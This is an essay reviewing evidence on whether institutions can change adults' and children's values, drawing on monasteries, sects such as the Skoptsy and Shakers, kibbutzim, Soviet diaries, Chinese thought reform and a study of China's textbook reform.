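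In their reply, *Studying human culture with small datasets and evolutionary models*, Micheletti, Ge and colleagues (2023) pointed out that a family gives up fewer children than this assumes when a younger son becomes a monk. In their sample, first-born laymen with a brother had 1.08 children on average, and younger brothers 0.45, which makes 1.53 for a pair. Among first-born men with just one younger brother, those whose brother was a monk had 1.59 times as many children as the others. Multiplying 1.08 by 1.59 gives about 1.72, slightly more than the pair. But the team's 2017 count included men born as late as 2000, so many of the younger brothers had probably not finished having children. The 2022 paper had also reported that men with a monk son had more grandchildren. When Micheletti and colleagues looked only at the 236 men with at least two sons, the difference was no longer statistically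 reliable. The data don't seem to show an obvious loss or a clear gain for families with a monk son.

Some wider evidence supports the idea that celibacy follows family property. Šaffa, Sherbaji and Mace (2026), in *Religious celibacy is linked to marriage and wealth transmission practices*, searched ethnographies of 352 societies and found lifelong religious celibacy in 51. Their model gave a probability above 99 per cent that it was more common where men did not take several wives. The evidence was weaker for a link with inherited land (89 per cent) and weaker still for one with large payments at marriage (67 per cent). They also mention that Thai monasticism declined in the 1960s, after compulsory schooling and new jobs had made sons less dependent on their parents.

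If parents send sons to monasteries because it gives them a secure household, religious merit and one less mouth to feed, a society can fill its monasteries without changing what most people want. But we can't infer from these benefits to the family what a son came to value after thirty years of prayer.

### Affluence and self-denial

Nicolas Baumard and colleagues proposed in 2015 that people's taste for asceticism depends on how well they live. Doctrines of self-discipline and compassion appeared between roughly 500 and 300 BC in China, the Ganges valley and the eastern Mediterranean. Using estimates of the energy ancient societies consumed as food, fuel and materials, the team found that these doctrines emerged once consumption passed about 20,000 kilocalories per person per day. State and population size predicted their emergence less well. *Material security, life history, and moralistic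 religions* summarises the proposed mechanism, in which prosperity and certainty move people away from grabbing resources and towards self-control and long-term cooperation, and they then prefer religions that match.

A study by Botero and colleagues of nearly 600 more recent societies seems to point the other way. According to *Why did doctrinal religions first appear in the Northern Subtropical Zone?*, it found that societies were more likely to believe in a god-given moral code where resources were scarce and the climate unstable. The findings conflict only partly, since people can believe in strict gods without admiring self-denial. But Baumard and colleagues had few independent cases, and estimates of ancient energy use are rough. Their explanation is also about individual preferences, which regional averages can't reveal.

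### The Skoptsy

Wealth does not explain the Skoptsy, or self-castrators, the Russian sect that took renunciation furthest. Church officials discovered them in Orel province in 1772, according to Engelstein's *From Heresy to Harm*. They had broken away from a group whose members already gave up meat, alcohol, swearing and sex, and danced in secret until they collapsed. Kondratii Selivanov, probably a runaway peasant, took literally Christ's words about men who make themselves eunuchs for the kingdom of heaven. Men had their testicles cut off and sometimes, later, the penis. Women had their nipples, breasts or parts of the outer genitals cut off. Believers called this "whitening". According to CDAMM, an online dictionary of apocalyptic movements, they were trying to recover humanity's original innocence.

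A recruit sat through hours of questions in a long white shirt, then swore to tell nobody, to cut his ties with the outside world, to treat the sect as his family, and to be castrated. In *Economic effects of voluntary religious castration on the informal provision of cooperation*, Vladimir Maltsev (2022) argues that this requirement selected for patient and devoted people, because only they would agree to it. It also made it hard for them to leave, because other Russians despised castrates and could recognise them by their high voices and thin beards. In return, the sect offered jobs, interest-free loans and an inheritance, and it bought serfs their freedom if they agreed to castration. An official report noted many childless widowers and infertile men among the recruits, who had less to lose by being castrated.

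This account doesn't require anyone's values to have changed much. But castration can't have screened every member, since by one count in 1866 only about 800 of some 5,400 had undergone it. It may also have done less to keep members from leaving than the account suggests. According to Engelstein, the physician whose report Maltsev relies on found high voices and sparse hair only in men castrated before puberty.

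Some of those men had joined as children. Converts had young relatives castrated, and peasants hired out sons and daughters to Skoptsy, who raised the children in the creed and allegedly kept them from their families. In court almost all the Skoptsy said they had chosen castration freely. But they had also sworn to protect one another, and a castrated boy had strong reason to believe the sacrifice had been worth it. Soviet courts broke up the sect in the early 1930s.

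### Children who could leave

The Shakers are a much better test. Ann Lee brought this English sect to America in 1774. Members confessed their sins to elders, owned everything in common and lived as celibates in large "families" of mostly unrelated men and women. Adults who joined signed a covenant and handed over their property. The Shakers had no children of their own, but *Prayers for Our Protection and Prosperity at Court* (1992) explains that their communities obtained and raised children who came without their parents. Many were orphans or came from families too poor to keep them. In 1840, the village of Tyringham, Massachusetts, had just over a hundred members, and more than 40 per cent of them were indentured children.

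These children had not chosen to join the Shakers. They lived for years among Shaker adults and under Shaker teaching, and could decide as adults whether to stay. Those who left took a trade, clothes, and perhaps some tools and a little money. In Smithsonian Magazine's *Living a Tradition*, Sister Frances, who came to the Sabbathday Lake community in Maine at age ten, says that most left. She describes herself as a defiant girl and a ringleader, and says "nobody expected I'd ever become a Shaker".

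The Shakers controlled a child's school, work and company, but they usually failed to make the child want a celibate life. Sister Frances remembers little pressure to join, so they might have persuaded more children if they had tried harder. Many children were also old enough on arrival to remember another home. The outlook lasted for a minority. Marshall (2019), in *Why Historians Should Examine Shaker Novels and Short Stories*, points to ledgers listing people who lived as Shakers for fifty, sixty or seventy years. But the Shakers could not replace these members. There had once been more than 6,000 Shakers, and the Los Angeles Times' *Vanishing Shakers Leave Lasting Legacy* reported seven left in the late 1980s, all women.

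Amish children also decide as young adults whether to stay, by accepting or refusing baptism, and most stay. *The Retention of Young People by the Quakers and the Amish* reports that the Amish in Ohio kept 83 per cent of their children on average in 2005. The very conservative Andy Weaver group kept 97 per cent, the Old Order 86 per cent and the more liberal New Order 60 per cent.

The strictest Amish groups may keep more of their young people for reasons other than stricter teaching. A young man who leaves the strictest group has to learn a whole new way of life, while one who leaves the New Order can join a nearby Mennonite church and change rather little. Families who find a strict group too hard may also have moved to a looser one, taking their doubts with them. The Amish have a large advantage over the Shakers that is also unrelated to teaching methods, because they ask their children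 to marry, raise a family and live near their parents, which most people want anyway.

### Recruits to the Unification Church

In the 1970s many parents in Britain and America believed that sects had found a way to change adults within days. The Unification Church, which Sun Myung Moon founded in South Korea in 1954, attracted students who gave up their degrees to raise money for it in the street. Newspapers called them Moonies and compared the church's methods with the thought reform of prisoners in China. Some parents paid "deprogrammers" to kidnap their children and argue them out of their new beliefs.

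Eileen Barker, a sociologist at the London School of Economics, spent several years finding out what happened to recruits. The church invited her to study it, but she did not agree until about two years later, when she had independent funding and a complete list of British members. Barker (2011) recalls that she chose interviewees from the list at random, talked to most of them for at least eight hours, and lived in the church's centres for days or weeks at a time. She also gave questionnaires to members and to control groups. The catalogue British Religion in Numbers records 224 members, 217 people who had attended workshops and 1,621 who had applied to attend one.

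Recruits typically met a member, visited a centre and then attended a two-day residential workshop, where they heard lectures on Moon's theology and received constant friendly attention. Those who were still interested went on to longer courses. According to the Spectator's 1984 review of Barker's book, *The Making of a Moonie*, 10 per cent of the people who took the two-day workshop joined for more than a week, and 4 per cent were full-time members two years later.

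The psychiatrist Marc Galanter found much the same in the United States. In *Psychological induction into the large-group*, he tested people during a 21-day series of workshops. After two days 71 per cent dropped out, and 9 per cent eventually joined. Those who stayed beyond the first workshop already liked the group more and accepted more of its creed than those who left. Those who joined had weaker personal ties outside the church than those who dropped out late.

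Nine in ten people who attended the workshops did not join, so the workshops could not override just anyone's will. They seem to have mainly selected people who were receptive and had few friends to pull them back. Barker found that the most vulnerable people tended not to join, or to leave quickly, so she did not think that joiners were simply weak or suggestible.

Benjamin Zablocki, an American sociologist who had studied communes since the 1960s, offered the best defence of the brainwashing account in a series of papers from 1997. He agreed that sects do not recruit by brainwashing, so the failure rate of weekend workshops is not evidence against his account. He used the word for what a charismatic group may later do to some of its committed members. It isolates them, breaks down their old sense of who they are and rebuilds it around the group, until they will carry out its wishes without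 supervision. If this succeeds, members find leaving psychologically unbearable, even when they are unhappy and physically free to go.

Zablocki's claim is coherent, and the recruitment figures limit its scope but don't refute it. Most people who joined the Unification Church in Britain left within two years, so leaving can't have been overwhelmingly difficult for them. The church may have transformed the 40 in a thousand who remained, or its way of life may have suited them.

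### What keeps a commune alive

Strict demands may help a group without changing anyone's values. If members have to give up alcohol, meat and contact with relatives, people who only want the benefits of membership will go elsewhere, and those who remain can trust one another more. *Cooperation and Commune Longevity* (Sosis and Bressler, 2003) tested this idea by recording the taboos, restrictions and rituals that each of 83 nineteenth-century American communes imposed. Religious communes with more demands lasted longer, but the number of demands made no difference among secular communes.

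Secular communes also failed sooner. Sosis found them up to four times as likely as religious ones to dissolve in any given year, according to a report in The Economist quoted on Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson's blog. One explanation is that people accept hardship more willingly when they think God requires it. But causation may also run the other way, because a leader can ask more of followers who are already devoted, and a commune that survives for fifty years has more time to make rules.

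Religion mattered less in a later and larger sample. *Where Have All the Communes Gone?* (Bader, Mencken and Parker, 2006) followed 454 modern American communes from 1995. After controlling for other differences, it found that a commune's population, age and land ownership had significant direct effects on its survival, but religion did not. A commune can last for a century while most of its members come and go, so its survival is weak evidence of how long any one person's values last.

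### The kibbutz

Adults joined Israeli kibbutzim voluntarily, and the community planned their children's upbringing. Jewish settlers founded the first kibbutz in 1910, and there are now more than 250. Members shared income equally and owned almost nothing themselves. In most kibbutzim, babies went soon after birth to a children's house, where they ate, slept and later studied with others of their age. They saw their parents for a few hours each day. The founders hoped to free women from housework and to raise people who would put the group before the family.

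Parents who had grown up in children's houses asked to have their own children sleep at home, and one kibbutz after another agreed. By the end of the 1990s, no kibbutz still had children sleep in the children's houses. The anthropologist Melford Spiro, who studied a kibbutz in 1951 and returned in 1975, found that women raised there wanted more time with their children than the founding women had. He attributed this partly to human nature. His critics replied that the kibbutz had never really tried equality, since women had always done nearly all the work in the children's houses.

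Belief in equal sharing weakened as well. According to Stanford Magazine, ideology had motivated most of the early arrivals, but people born on a kibbutz were less zealous and gave more weight to practical matters. In *The Limits of Equality* (2007), the economist Ran Abramitzky found that the most productive members were the most likely to leave, and that fewer people left rich kibbutzim, where they would have to give up more. "You can take your brain with you, but you can't take your house," he told Stanford Magazine. In *Testing Self-Selection in Migration*, he showed that people who joined had been earning less than those who did not, especially among the better educated. Kibbutzim put applicants through long trial periods, partly to guard against people who would take more than they gave.

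Those who stayed did cooperate, but more with one another than with outsiders. The economist Bradley Ruffle and the anthropologist Richard Sosis had pairs of anonymous players each decide how much to take from an envelope holding 100 shekels. If the two claims came to more than 100, neither player got anything. Otherwise, players kept what they claimed, and the researchers increased the remainder by half and split it equally, so the pair earned more the less they took. Kibbutz members took less when paired with another member than with someone from a city. With city people, they were no more cooperative than city people were. Kibbutz life may have taught them to cooperate with fellow members without making them more generous to outsiders, or they may have expected a stranger from the city to take more.

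## Testimony from totalitarian states and from prisoners under thought reform

People joined monasteries and sects individually, and most could leave. The Soviet, Nazi and Chinese communist governments ruled millions who had never chosen to join, so selection is a much weaker explanation for what those people came to believe. But citizens who could lose their jobs, homes or lives for the wrong opinion had strong reasons to hide what they thought. Diaries, interviews with refugees and the accounts of released prisoners are the best evidence of what they may have been hiding.

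### The people the regimes wanted

The Bolsheviks hoped to produce a New Soviet Man. In 1924 Leon Trotsky predicted that under communism the average person would rise to the level of an Aristotle or a Goethe. According to Krylova (2017), historians usually define the New Man more modestly, as someone willing, or even eager, to merge his personal life with that of the collective.

The American historian Claudia Koonz argued in *The Nazi Conscience* (2003) that the Nazis also had a moral ideal. They asked Germans to be honest, generous and self-sacrificing towards other members of their race, and taught that nobody owed Jews anything. Koonz thought that sober lectures and scientific-sounding school materials did more to win over respectable Germans than the crude hatred in newspapers like *Der Stürmer*.

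Mao Zedong wrote in 1958 that China's 600 million people were "poor and blank". He considered this an advantage because one can paint the newest and most beautiful pictures on a blank sheet of paper. In practice, however, his party did not treat people as blank. Its theorists held that everyone who had grown up in the old society still carried "ideological poisons", which had to be removed before a new man could emerge.

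All three governments organised young people. The Soviet Union had the Pioneers for children and the Komsomol for older teenagers and young adults, and from 1939 German law required children to join the Hitler Youth at ten. Communist parties also relied on self-criticism, in which a member confessed his faults at a meeting and his colleagues pointed out others. Citizens denounced one another to the police or the party, sometimes from conviction and sometimes to get a neighbour's room.

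The state was often both employer and landlord, so it could punish people for their opinions without arresting them. It also kept files on them. A New York Review of Books review of Sheila Fitzpatrick's *Tear Off the Masks!* describes how Soviet citizens wrote summaries of their own lives for these files, and how their careers depended on proving that they came from the working class. Someone whose father had owned a shop or a good farm therefore had reason to lie.

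### Diaries from Stalin's time

In the interview *Revolution on My Mind* (Čulík, 2006), the German historian Jochen Hellbeck says he had expected any diary from the Stalin years to be an act of defiance, like Winston Smith's in *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. Then in 1990 an archive in Moscow showed him the notebooks of Stepan Podlubny, the son of a Ukrainian kulak, the Soviet term for a supposedly rich peasant. The state had taken the family's property and exiled his father. Podlubny escaped to Moscow and passed himself off as a worker.

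Podlubny was afraid of exposure, but he used his diary to examine himself rather than to complain about the people he feared. He checked whether he was really turning into the worker he claimed to be and looked for remnants of the kulak in himself. He had some hope because the children of kulaks could legally regain full civil rights through five years of sincere work for the state, though the law didn't specify how to prove sincerity. By the end of 1937 the police had arrested his mother, and his faith in the government gave way to bitterness.

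Hellbeck's *Revolution on My Mind* (2006) follows Podlubny and three other diarists, among them Zinaida Denisevskaya, a provincial schoolteacher who had admired extreme individualism as a young woman. Many of the diarists Hellbeck read wanted badly to belong to the collective and feared being excluded from it. They had doubts too, and some called Stalin a tyrant, but they expected history to correct him. Most kept their diaries to themselves and wrote things that could have sent them to prison, so they were probably not performing for the police.

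The diaries are therefore good evidence that their writers were sincere, but weaker evidence that the party had engineered that sincerity. Hellbeck's diarists often complained that the party gave them plenty of practical orders but no ethical code, and they tried to work one out for themselves. Russia also had a revolutionary tradition long before the Bolsheviks took power, and Edele points out in his review of the book, *Revolution on my mind*, that Hellbeck came to treat the state and its propaganda as one part of that tradition.

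Hellbeck also chose his diarists because they examined themselves. He left out travel diaries, writers' notebooks and plain chronicles of daily life. Edele notes how little space Hellbeck gave to diarists who didn't fit. Nina Lugovskaia, a Moscow schoolgirl born after the revolution, daydreamed about killing Stalin. The peasant Ignat Frolov wrote about potatoes and the weather, and mentioned the "godless communists" in passing. Hellbeck once claimed that Soviet citizens could not form a dissident identity because no other political language was available to them. Lugovskaia is a counterexample to that claim, which he later dropped.

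Like historians, the secret police had trouble telling belief from pretence. They arrested the poet Olga Bergholz in December 1938 and returned her diary when they released her half a year later. An official had underlined the passages in which she mourned Sergei Kirov, the Leningrad party leader murdered in 1934. He took her grief for an enemy's cunning. Bergholz wrote that she could never again keep a sincere diary, because she would always imagine how a prosecutor might read it.

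### Speaking Bolshevik

Other historians have paid more attention to what people did in public. In *Magnetic mountain* (1995), Kotkin studied Magnitogorsk, a steel city that the Soviet government built in the Urals from 1929. Its inhabitants learned to describe themselves in official terms, such as shock workers or proletarians by birth, because this "speaking Bolshevik", as Kotkin called it, helped them get jobs, rooms and promotion. They had to take part as if they believed what they said, whether or not they did.

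Soviet subjects were doing more than pretending under threat. *Stalinism as a Civilization* (2004) explains that Kotkin stressed how willingly they took part and how well the system integrated them, whereas earlier writers had pictured them as crushed and isolated. A young welder who had learned to read in Magnitogorsk might well have been proud of the place, and after calling himself a builder of socialism at a few hundred meetings, he may not have known how far he meant it.

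By the 1970s, official Soviet language had become ritual. The anthropologist Alexei Yurchak, who grew up in Leningrad, described in *Everything Was Forever, Until It Was No More* (2005) how Komsomol secretaries assembled speeches from phrases in earlier speeches. Members read novels during the meetings and raised their hands to vote in favour. Yurchak argued that many of these people still took education, friendship, equality and unselfish work seriously, and thought of these as socialist values. In his account, they ignored the literal meaning of the resolutions they voted for but did not secretly oppose them.

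These accounts can all be right, since Hellbeck limits his claims to the years before 1941, especially the 1930s, while Yurchak describes people born a generation or two later. If so, the diarists' fervour did not pass to their grandchildren, even though the schools, the youth league and the party were still operating.

### What the refugees kept

In 1950 and 1951 a team from Harvard questioned Soviet citizens who were in Germany or Austria when the war ended and would not go home. Some had been prisoners of war or forced labourers, and others had left with the retreating German army. The team recorded 329 long life histories and collected about 2,700 questionnaires. The sociologist Alex Inkeles and the psychologist Raymond Bauer published the main results in *The Soviet Citizen* (1959).

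These refugees were a poor sample of the Soviet population. They had all refused to go back, and Ukrainians were heavily overrepresented. The refugees were also talking to Americans at the height of the Cold War, and many hoped to emigrate to the United States. Inkeles and Bauer therefore put less weight on overall percentages than on differences between groups, such as the young and the old or peasants and professionals. They also compared people who had left the Soviet Union by choice with people whom the Germans had taken by force.

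The Soviet refugees hated the police terror, the collective farms and the country's leaders. Yet most of them wanted a future Russian government to keep free schooling, free medical care and state ownership of heavy industry. Younger refugees accepted Soviet institutions more readily than older ones did. The sample's bias makes their support for these institutions more convincing, because refugees had strong reasons to sound anti-communist.

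It is less clear that Soviet teaching was responsible for these views. People can come to value free medical care because they have needed it, and Britain created a National Health Service in 1948 without Soviet teaching. Wanting the state to run the steelworks may also be a belief about what works rather than a value. The difference between young and old looks more like an effect of upbringing, but young people had also gained most from the new schools and had never owned farms that the state could take.

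### How a loyal country can turn in a few weeks

Timur Kuran's idea of preference falsification helps explain why even well-informed observers misjudge what people think. *Sparks and prairie fires* (Kuran, 1989) begins with revolutions that surprised nearly everyone, including the revolutionaries. The CIA concluded in September 1977 that the Shah of Iran's position was very secure, and sixteen months later he was gone. Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution from exile, privately doubted in the spring of 1978 that it would succeed. As late as that December, his aides were looking for a country that would take him when his French visa expired.

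In Kuran's model, people who choose a side in public weigh up how others will treat them and how much they dislike pretending. Let x be a person's private view, from 0 (entirely for the government) to 1 (entirely for the opposition), and let S be the share of the public that she expects to side openly with the opposition. She joins the opposition when

F(S) + N(x) > f(1 − S) + N(1 − x).

F is what a person gains from others by being known as a supporter of the opposition, and f is what she gains by being known as a supporter of the government. Each rises with the size of that camp. N is the satisfaction of being honest, which is greater the closer her public position is to her private one. As S, the opposition's share of the population, grows, F(S) rises and f(1 − S) falls, so people with less and less private sympathy for the opposition join it. Each person therefore has a threshold, the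 size that the open opposition must reach before she joins.

Suppose two towns have ten adults each. In both, A to H dislike the government, while I and J like it. The table gives the number of other people who must already be protesting before each adult will join.

| | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First town | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | never |
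| Second town | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | never |

At first nobody protests, because everyone is waiting for somebody else to start, so all ten people in each town appear loyal. Then a policeman beats up A's brother, and A becomes angry enough to protest alone. In the first town B joins A, C joins the two of them, and so on up to H. By then it is dangerous to be known as a friend of the government, so person I joins too, and only J holds out. In one afternoon, nine of the ten have publicly turned against the government, although only A's feelings about it have changed.

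In the second town, C wants to see three protesters first. A and B go out, nobody follows, and the police arrest them. The two towns have the same number of people who dislike the government and differ only in how nervous C is. The sociologist Mark Granovetter and the economist Thomas Schelling described such thresholds in the 1970s. In *What Cascade Theories Don’t Tell Us*, Slee (2012) sums up their finding that very small differences in the distribution of thresholds can lead to very different outcomes.

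Kuran later applied the theory to Eastern Europe in *Now out of Never* (1991). He argued that East Europeans had hidden their dislike of their governments, and so had misled everyone, including themselves, about the chances of an uprising. In May 1989 the East German government announced that 98.85 per cent of voters had supported its candidates in local elections. The figures were partly fraudulent, but most citizens had turned up and cast the required vote. In November the government lost control of the Berlin Wall. A few months later, 76 per cent of East Germans polled by the Allensbach Institute said the revolution had taken them completely by surprise.

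So professions of loyalty under such a government are poor evidence of what people think, and what they say after it falls may be no better. A historian who interviewed people in the first town a year later would probably hear person I say that he had always hated the old regime.

Kuran's theory is also limited because it takes private views as given and covers only when people will reveal them. Suppose that years of schooling had really converted five of the eight who disliked the government. All ten people in the town would have looked loyal, just as before, so we couldn't tell from appearances whether the schooling had worked. Yurchak's Komsomol members complicate the theory further, because someone who has never made up his mind about the party has no hidden opinion to reveal.

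### Prisoners of the Chinese

Thought reform was the Chinese communist programme of confession and re-education, carried out in universities, offices and villages as well as in prisons. The American journalist Edward Hunter introduced the word "brainwashing" for it, and many people in the West came to believe it was irresistible. In *Thought Reform and the Psychology of Totalism* (1961), the American psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton tested that idea against the experience of people who had been through the process. He interviewed 25 Westerners and 15 Chinese, most of them in Hong Kong in 1954 and 1955. He saw most of the Westerners within days of their release, typically for 15 to 20 hours each, and visited many of them again three or four years later.

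One of them, whom he calls Jane Darrow, was a Canadian teacher and a missionary's daughter who had spent more than half her life in China. She was treated much like other prisoners. Interrogators questioned her at length, kept her in chains and made her stand for up to 36 hours at a time, while her cellmates attacked her for being backward. Within days she had confessed to spying, though she did not believe at the time that she had done it.

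The pressure then shifted from her actions to her character. When she said that she had lived as a parasite, her cellmates responded so warmly that she said more of the same. She meant this as an act, but she hated being dishonest and began to think that the others, who seemed to feel real guilt, were better people than she was. Eventually she came to feel that she had been evil. She read Marxist books, some at her own request, and admired the prison officials' dedication. She never fully believed that she had spied, and when she admitted this near the end of her imprisonment, the officials praised her honesty. When she was released after more than four years, she defended the people who had imprisoned her.

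Schein, Schneier and Barker (1961) found in *Coercive Persuasion* that guilt was just as important. They interviewed fifteen people, chosen because they had faced the full force of thought reform and had either yielded or successfully resisted. The interrogators took arrest as proof of guilt and tried one accusation after another until they found one the prisoner couldn't easily refute. One American held out for two years, then remembered leaving a friend's house one morning in 1948 and finding a man on the doorstep who had starved to death. He realised that he had been less sorry for the man than annoyed at having his day spoiled.

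He could feel ashamed of that without adopting any new value. Schein and colleagues point out that the communists' ideal person was morally perfect by non-communist standards too, so a prisoner was likely to recognise the faults his cellmates accused him of. Thought reform seems to have worked largely by getting prisoners to condemn their earlier lives by values they already held, such as honesty and concern for the poor. It added mostly beliefs, for instance that the new government was ending poverty and that foreigners had caused it.

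The change seldom lasted. Lifton regarded only one of the 25 Westerners, a Jesuit he calls Father Simon, as a truly successful convert. He knew of at most two more among the scores of other released prisoners he had heard about. Darrow gradually gave up her extreme position. Three or four years after their release, most of the group judged communism more harshly than before their arrest, though many still felt some of the guilt and fear from prison.

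Lifton could interview only people who agreed to talk, and two apparent converts who passed through Hong Kong refused, so one in 25 can't be treated as a conversion rate. Still, the jailers had nearly total control over these prisoners for years, and they should have been able to change adults' values at will if anyone could.

The follow-up visits also showed how quickly memory changes. A bishop who had resisted told Lifton he had outwitted his captors at every turn and conceded nothing, which Lifton knew from the earlier interviews was untrue. Father Simon's memory had changed in the other direction, leaving out the brutality of the prison. Lifton could detect these changes because he had notes from the time of release or from other witnesses, which few people who collect memories of dictatorships have.

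### Prisoners of war in Korea

American soldiers captured in the Korean War went through a milder version of the same programme, and many of them signed petitions or made broadcasts for the enemy. Global Dashboard quotes Schein's finding that only a few men avoided collaboration altogether, and that most did things that seemed trivial to them but that the Chinese could use. A guard might ask a man to agree that America had its faults, then to write a few down, and later to read the list aloud to other prisoners.

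This alarmed the American public, but Schein and colleagues concluded that most of the collaboration involved no change of belief. The Chinese had broken up the prisoners' friendships and chain of command, so each man faced his captors largely alone. This worked well as social control but not as indoctrination. But the journalist Eugene Kinkead wrote of a widespread moral collapse among the prisoners. According to Hamilton, only 14 per cent of the men in one of Schein's samples had mentioned anything like this.

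At the end of the Korean War, about 3,700 American prisoners returned home, while 21 refused and went to China instead. Even those 21 were not all converts. Some had informed on fellow prisoners and feared a court martial. Clarence Adams, a black soldier from Memphis, said he wanted to escape racial discrimination. Most of the 21 left China within about a dozen years.

About 14,000 of the roughly 21,000 Chinese prisoners held on the other side also refused repatriation, and nearly all of them went to Taiwan. Their refusal is weak evidence that thought reform had failed with China's own soldiers, because many of them had earlier served in the Nationalist army. Anti-communist prisoners also controlled much of the camps, where they beat men who wanted to go home and tattooed slogans on them.

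### Chinese intellectuals and the Hundred Flowers

The Chinese government cared far more about reforming its own citizens than about reforming a few thousand foreigners. Lifton concluded from his Chinese interviewees and other informants that thought reform had worked better on Chinese people than on Westerners, partly because it appealed to their patriotism and offered them a place in the new society. He thought that many students, perhaps a majority of those between 15 and 22, had become zealous converts in the early years. Conversion became rarer with age, and his informants often named thirty as the dividing line. Most intellectuals adapted, accepting some of the teaching and getting on with their careers, while a minority silently resisted.

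These estimates came from people who had left, and leaving was often a sign that thought reform had failed with them. They also had a new audience to please. Lifton's Chinese interviewees tended to recite anti-communist clichés in their first few sessions, and took weeks or months to reveal the inner conflicts that thought reform had stirred up.

Premier Zhou Enlai reported in about 1956 that 41 per cent of 141 teachers at four colleges were "progressive", up from 18 per cent six years earlier, and that the "backward" share had fallen from 28 to 15 per cent. But officials compiled these figures, and teachers knew what the officials wanted to hear.

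A rough test of thought reform came in 1957, when Mao invited intellectuals to criticise the party under the slogan "let the hundred flowers bloom". Hardly anyone accepted at first, but once the party pressed them to speak, they attacked its privileges, its claim to infallibility and even Mao. A professor in Peking called the term "thought reform" repulsive and said he wasn't aware of anything wrong with his thought. The leaders seem to have been unprepared for this. After about a month they turned on the critics, many of whom then publicly confessed to bourgeois influences.

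The episode closely resembles Kuran's first town until the police stepped in. It proves that plenty of hidden opposition remained after eight years of campaigns, but not that the campaigns had converted nobody. Those who spoke out had chosen to, and some of the sharpest critics were party members who may have been angry because they believed in the party's promises.

Testimony can establish that some people internalised these outlooks. Podlubny examined his conscience in a notebook he showed to nobody in power, and Father Simon remained a communist for years in the West, where this is very unlikely to have helped him as a Jesuit. But such cases don't show how common this was, because diarists, refugees and willing interviewees are self-selected. They also don't show how long a belief would have lasted. Lifton (1968) recalled that each of his Chinese interviewees had held a series of beliefs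 with real feeling and could readily abandon one for the next.

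## Natural experiments with school curricula and political regimes

To measure how much a government's teaching changes people, a researcher would ideally assign half of a country's children at random to one curriculum and half to another. Governments don't do this, but natural experiments sometimes come close. One province may get new textbooks a year before its neighbour, or occupying armies may divide a country and leave its people under different governments for forty years. These comparisons are reliable only to the extent that the two groups were similar beforehand.

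### New politics textbooks in China

Between 2004 and 2010, the Chinese government replaced high-school textbooks province by province. The education ministry wanted schools to give pupils "a correct worldview, a correct view on life, and a correct value system". The chairman of the committee that rewrote the politics textbook described the work as an act of state, not an academic exercise.

The new politics books were about a fifth longer than the old ones, but the word "election" appeared 120 times, up from twice, and "democracy" 282 times, up from 11. Mentions of "market economy" fell from 208 to 67. New passages explained that the law binds officials, that citizens should take part in politics in an orderly way under the Communist Party's leadership, and that markets left to themselves cause waste and inequality. The university entrance examination changed to match, so pupils had to learn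 the new material.

In *Curriculum and Ideology*, Cantoni, Chen and colleagues (2017) used the staggered timetable to measure the new textbooks' effects. In the spring of 2013 they surveyed nearly 2,000 Peking University undergraduates who had entered high school in 29 provinces between 2006 and 2009. Students who had used the new textbooks were younger and more often came from provinces that had changed early, which tended to be richer. Simply comparing them with students who had used the old textbooks would therefore have been misleading.

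The researchers instead used difference in differences. Hebei province introduced the new books for students who entered high school in 2009, and Sichuan did so for those who entered in 2010. Suppose, with invented figures, that average trust in officials rose from 3.1 among Hebei students who entered in 2008 to 3.4 among those who entered in 2009, and from 3.2 to 3.3 in Sichuan, where both groups used the old books. The estimated effect of the new books is Hebei's increase of 0.3 minus Sichuan's increase of 0.1, which is 0.2.

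With many provinces and years, the same idea becomes an equation:

y(i,c,p) = γ(c) + δ(p) + β × New(c,p) + ε(i,c,p).

Here y is the answer given by student i, who entered high school in year c in province p. γ(c) is whatever is common to everyone who entered in that year, and δ(p) is whatever is common to everyone from that province. New is 1 if students of that year and province used the new books and 0 if they used the old ones. β is the effect of the new books, and ε is everything else about the student.

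The estimate is right only if, without the reform, attitudes in the provinces that changed textbooks would have followed the same trend as attitudes elsewhere. An earthquake or a boom in Hebei would not matter much, because it would affect pupils who entered in 2008 about as much as those who entered in 2009. To bias the estimate, something would have to affect one school year but not the year above it. Cantoni and colleagues looked for signs of this and found little. Attitudes had not begun to shift in the years before the new books arrived, and controlling for school spending, provincial income or changes of governor made little difference to the estimate. About 94 per cent of the students identified the cover of the textbook they should have used under the reform timetable, so the new books had reached the classroom.

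### What the students took from the books

The table shows the effects on eight groups of questions, measured in standard deviations, which describe how much students differ from one another. An effect of 0.25 would move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 60th. Positive numbers are changes in the direction the government wanted. An effect smaller than about twice its standard error could easily be due to chance.

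| Attitude or behaviour | Effect | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in government officials | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| Seeing officials as honest and public-spirited | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| Seeing China as democratic | 0.21 | 0.07 |
| Doubting the political judgement of ordinary people | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| Sense of unity with ethnic minorities | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Concern for the environment | −0.16 | 0.10 |
| Political activity | 0.08 | 0.09 |
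| Keeping out of stocks and bonds | 0.21 | 0.07 |

Students who had used the new books were also about 9 percentage points more likely to doubt that a market economy is always best. Their trust in banks, foreign investors, non-governmental organisations and people in general did not change, so the books had not simply made them more trusting overall.

Cantoni and colleagues also calculated persuasion rates, the share of people without the desired view who came to hold it because of the books. The median rate across all the questions was 8 per cent, and the rate for trust in local government was 47 per cent. Earlier research had estimated a rate of 3 to 8 per cent for the American channel Fox News, though schools teach their pupils for three years and can examine them at the end.

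Peking University students are an unusual group to study. They had learned the textbooks better than most students, which would make the effects larger than elsewhere, but they also have a reputation for being liberal and critical, which would make the effects smaller. Only 18.6 per cent of undergraduates answered the survey. The researchers later got answers from 347 of 446 students who had ignored it, and the effects were in the same direction as in the first sample for 8 of 12 groups of questions. The effect on doubt about the judgement of ordinary people was one of those that reversed, though the second sample was too small to be conclusive.

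The estimates are also less certain than they appear in the table. The standard errors allow for similarities only among students who entered high school in the same province and year. Allowing for similarities among all students from a province, whatever their year, raises the probability of getting such a large effect on trust by chance from 0.6 per cent to about 6 per cent. The corresponding probability for the effect on seeing China as democratic is lower, at 3 per cent.

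The students were probably not just reciting answers they had learned. The survey was confidential, few of its questions looked like examination questions, and the answers varied a great deal. Almost two-thirds of the students rated their trust in local government at 3 or less out of 5. The effects were also much the same among science students, for whom the politics examination mattered little. But students may still have learned from the textbooks which opinions were respectable.

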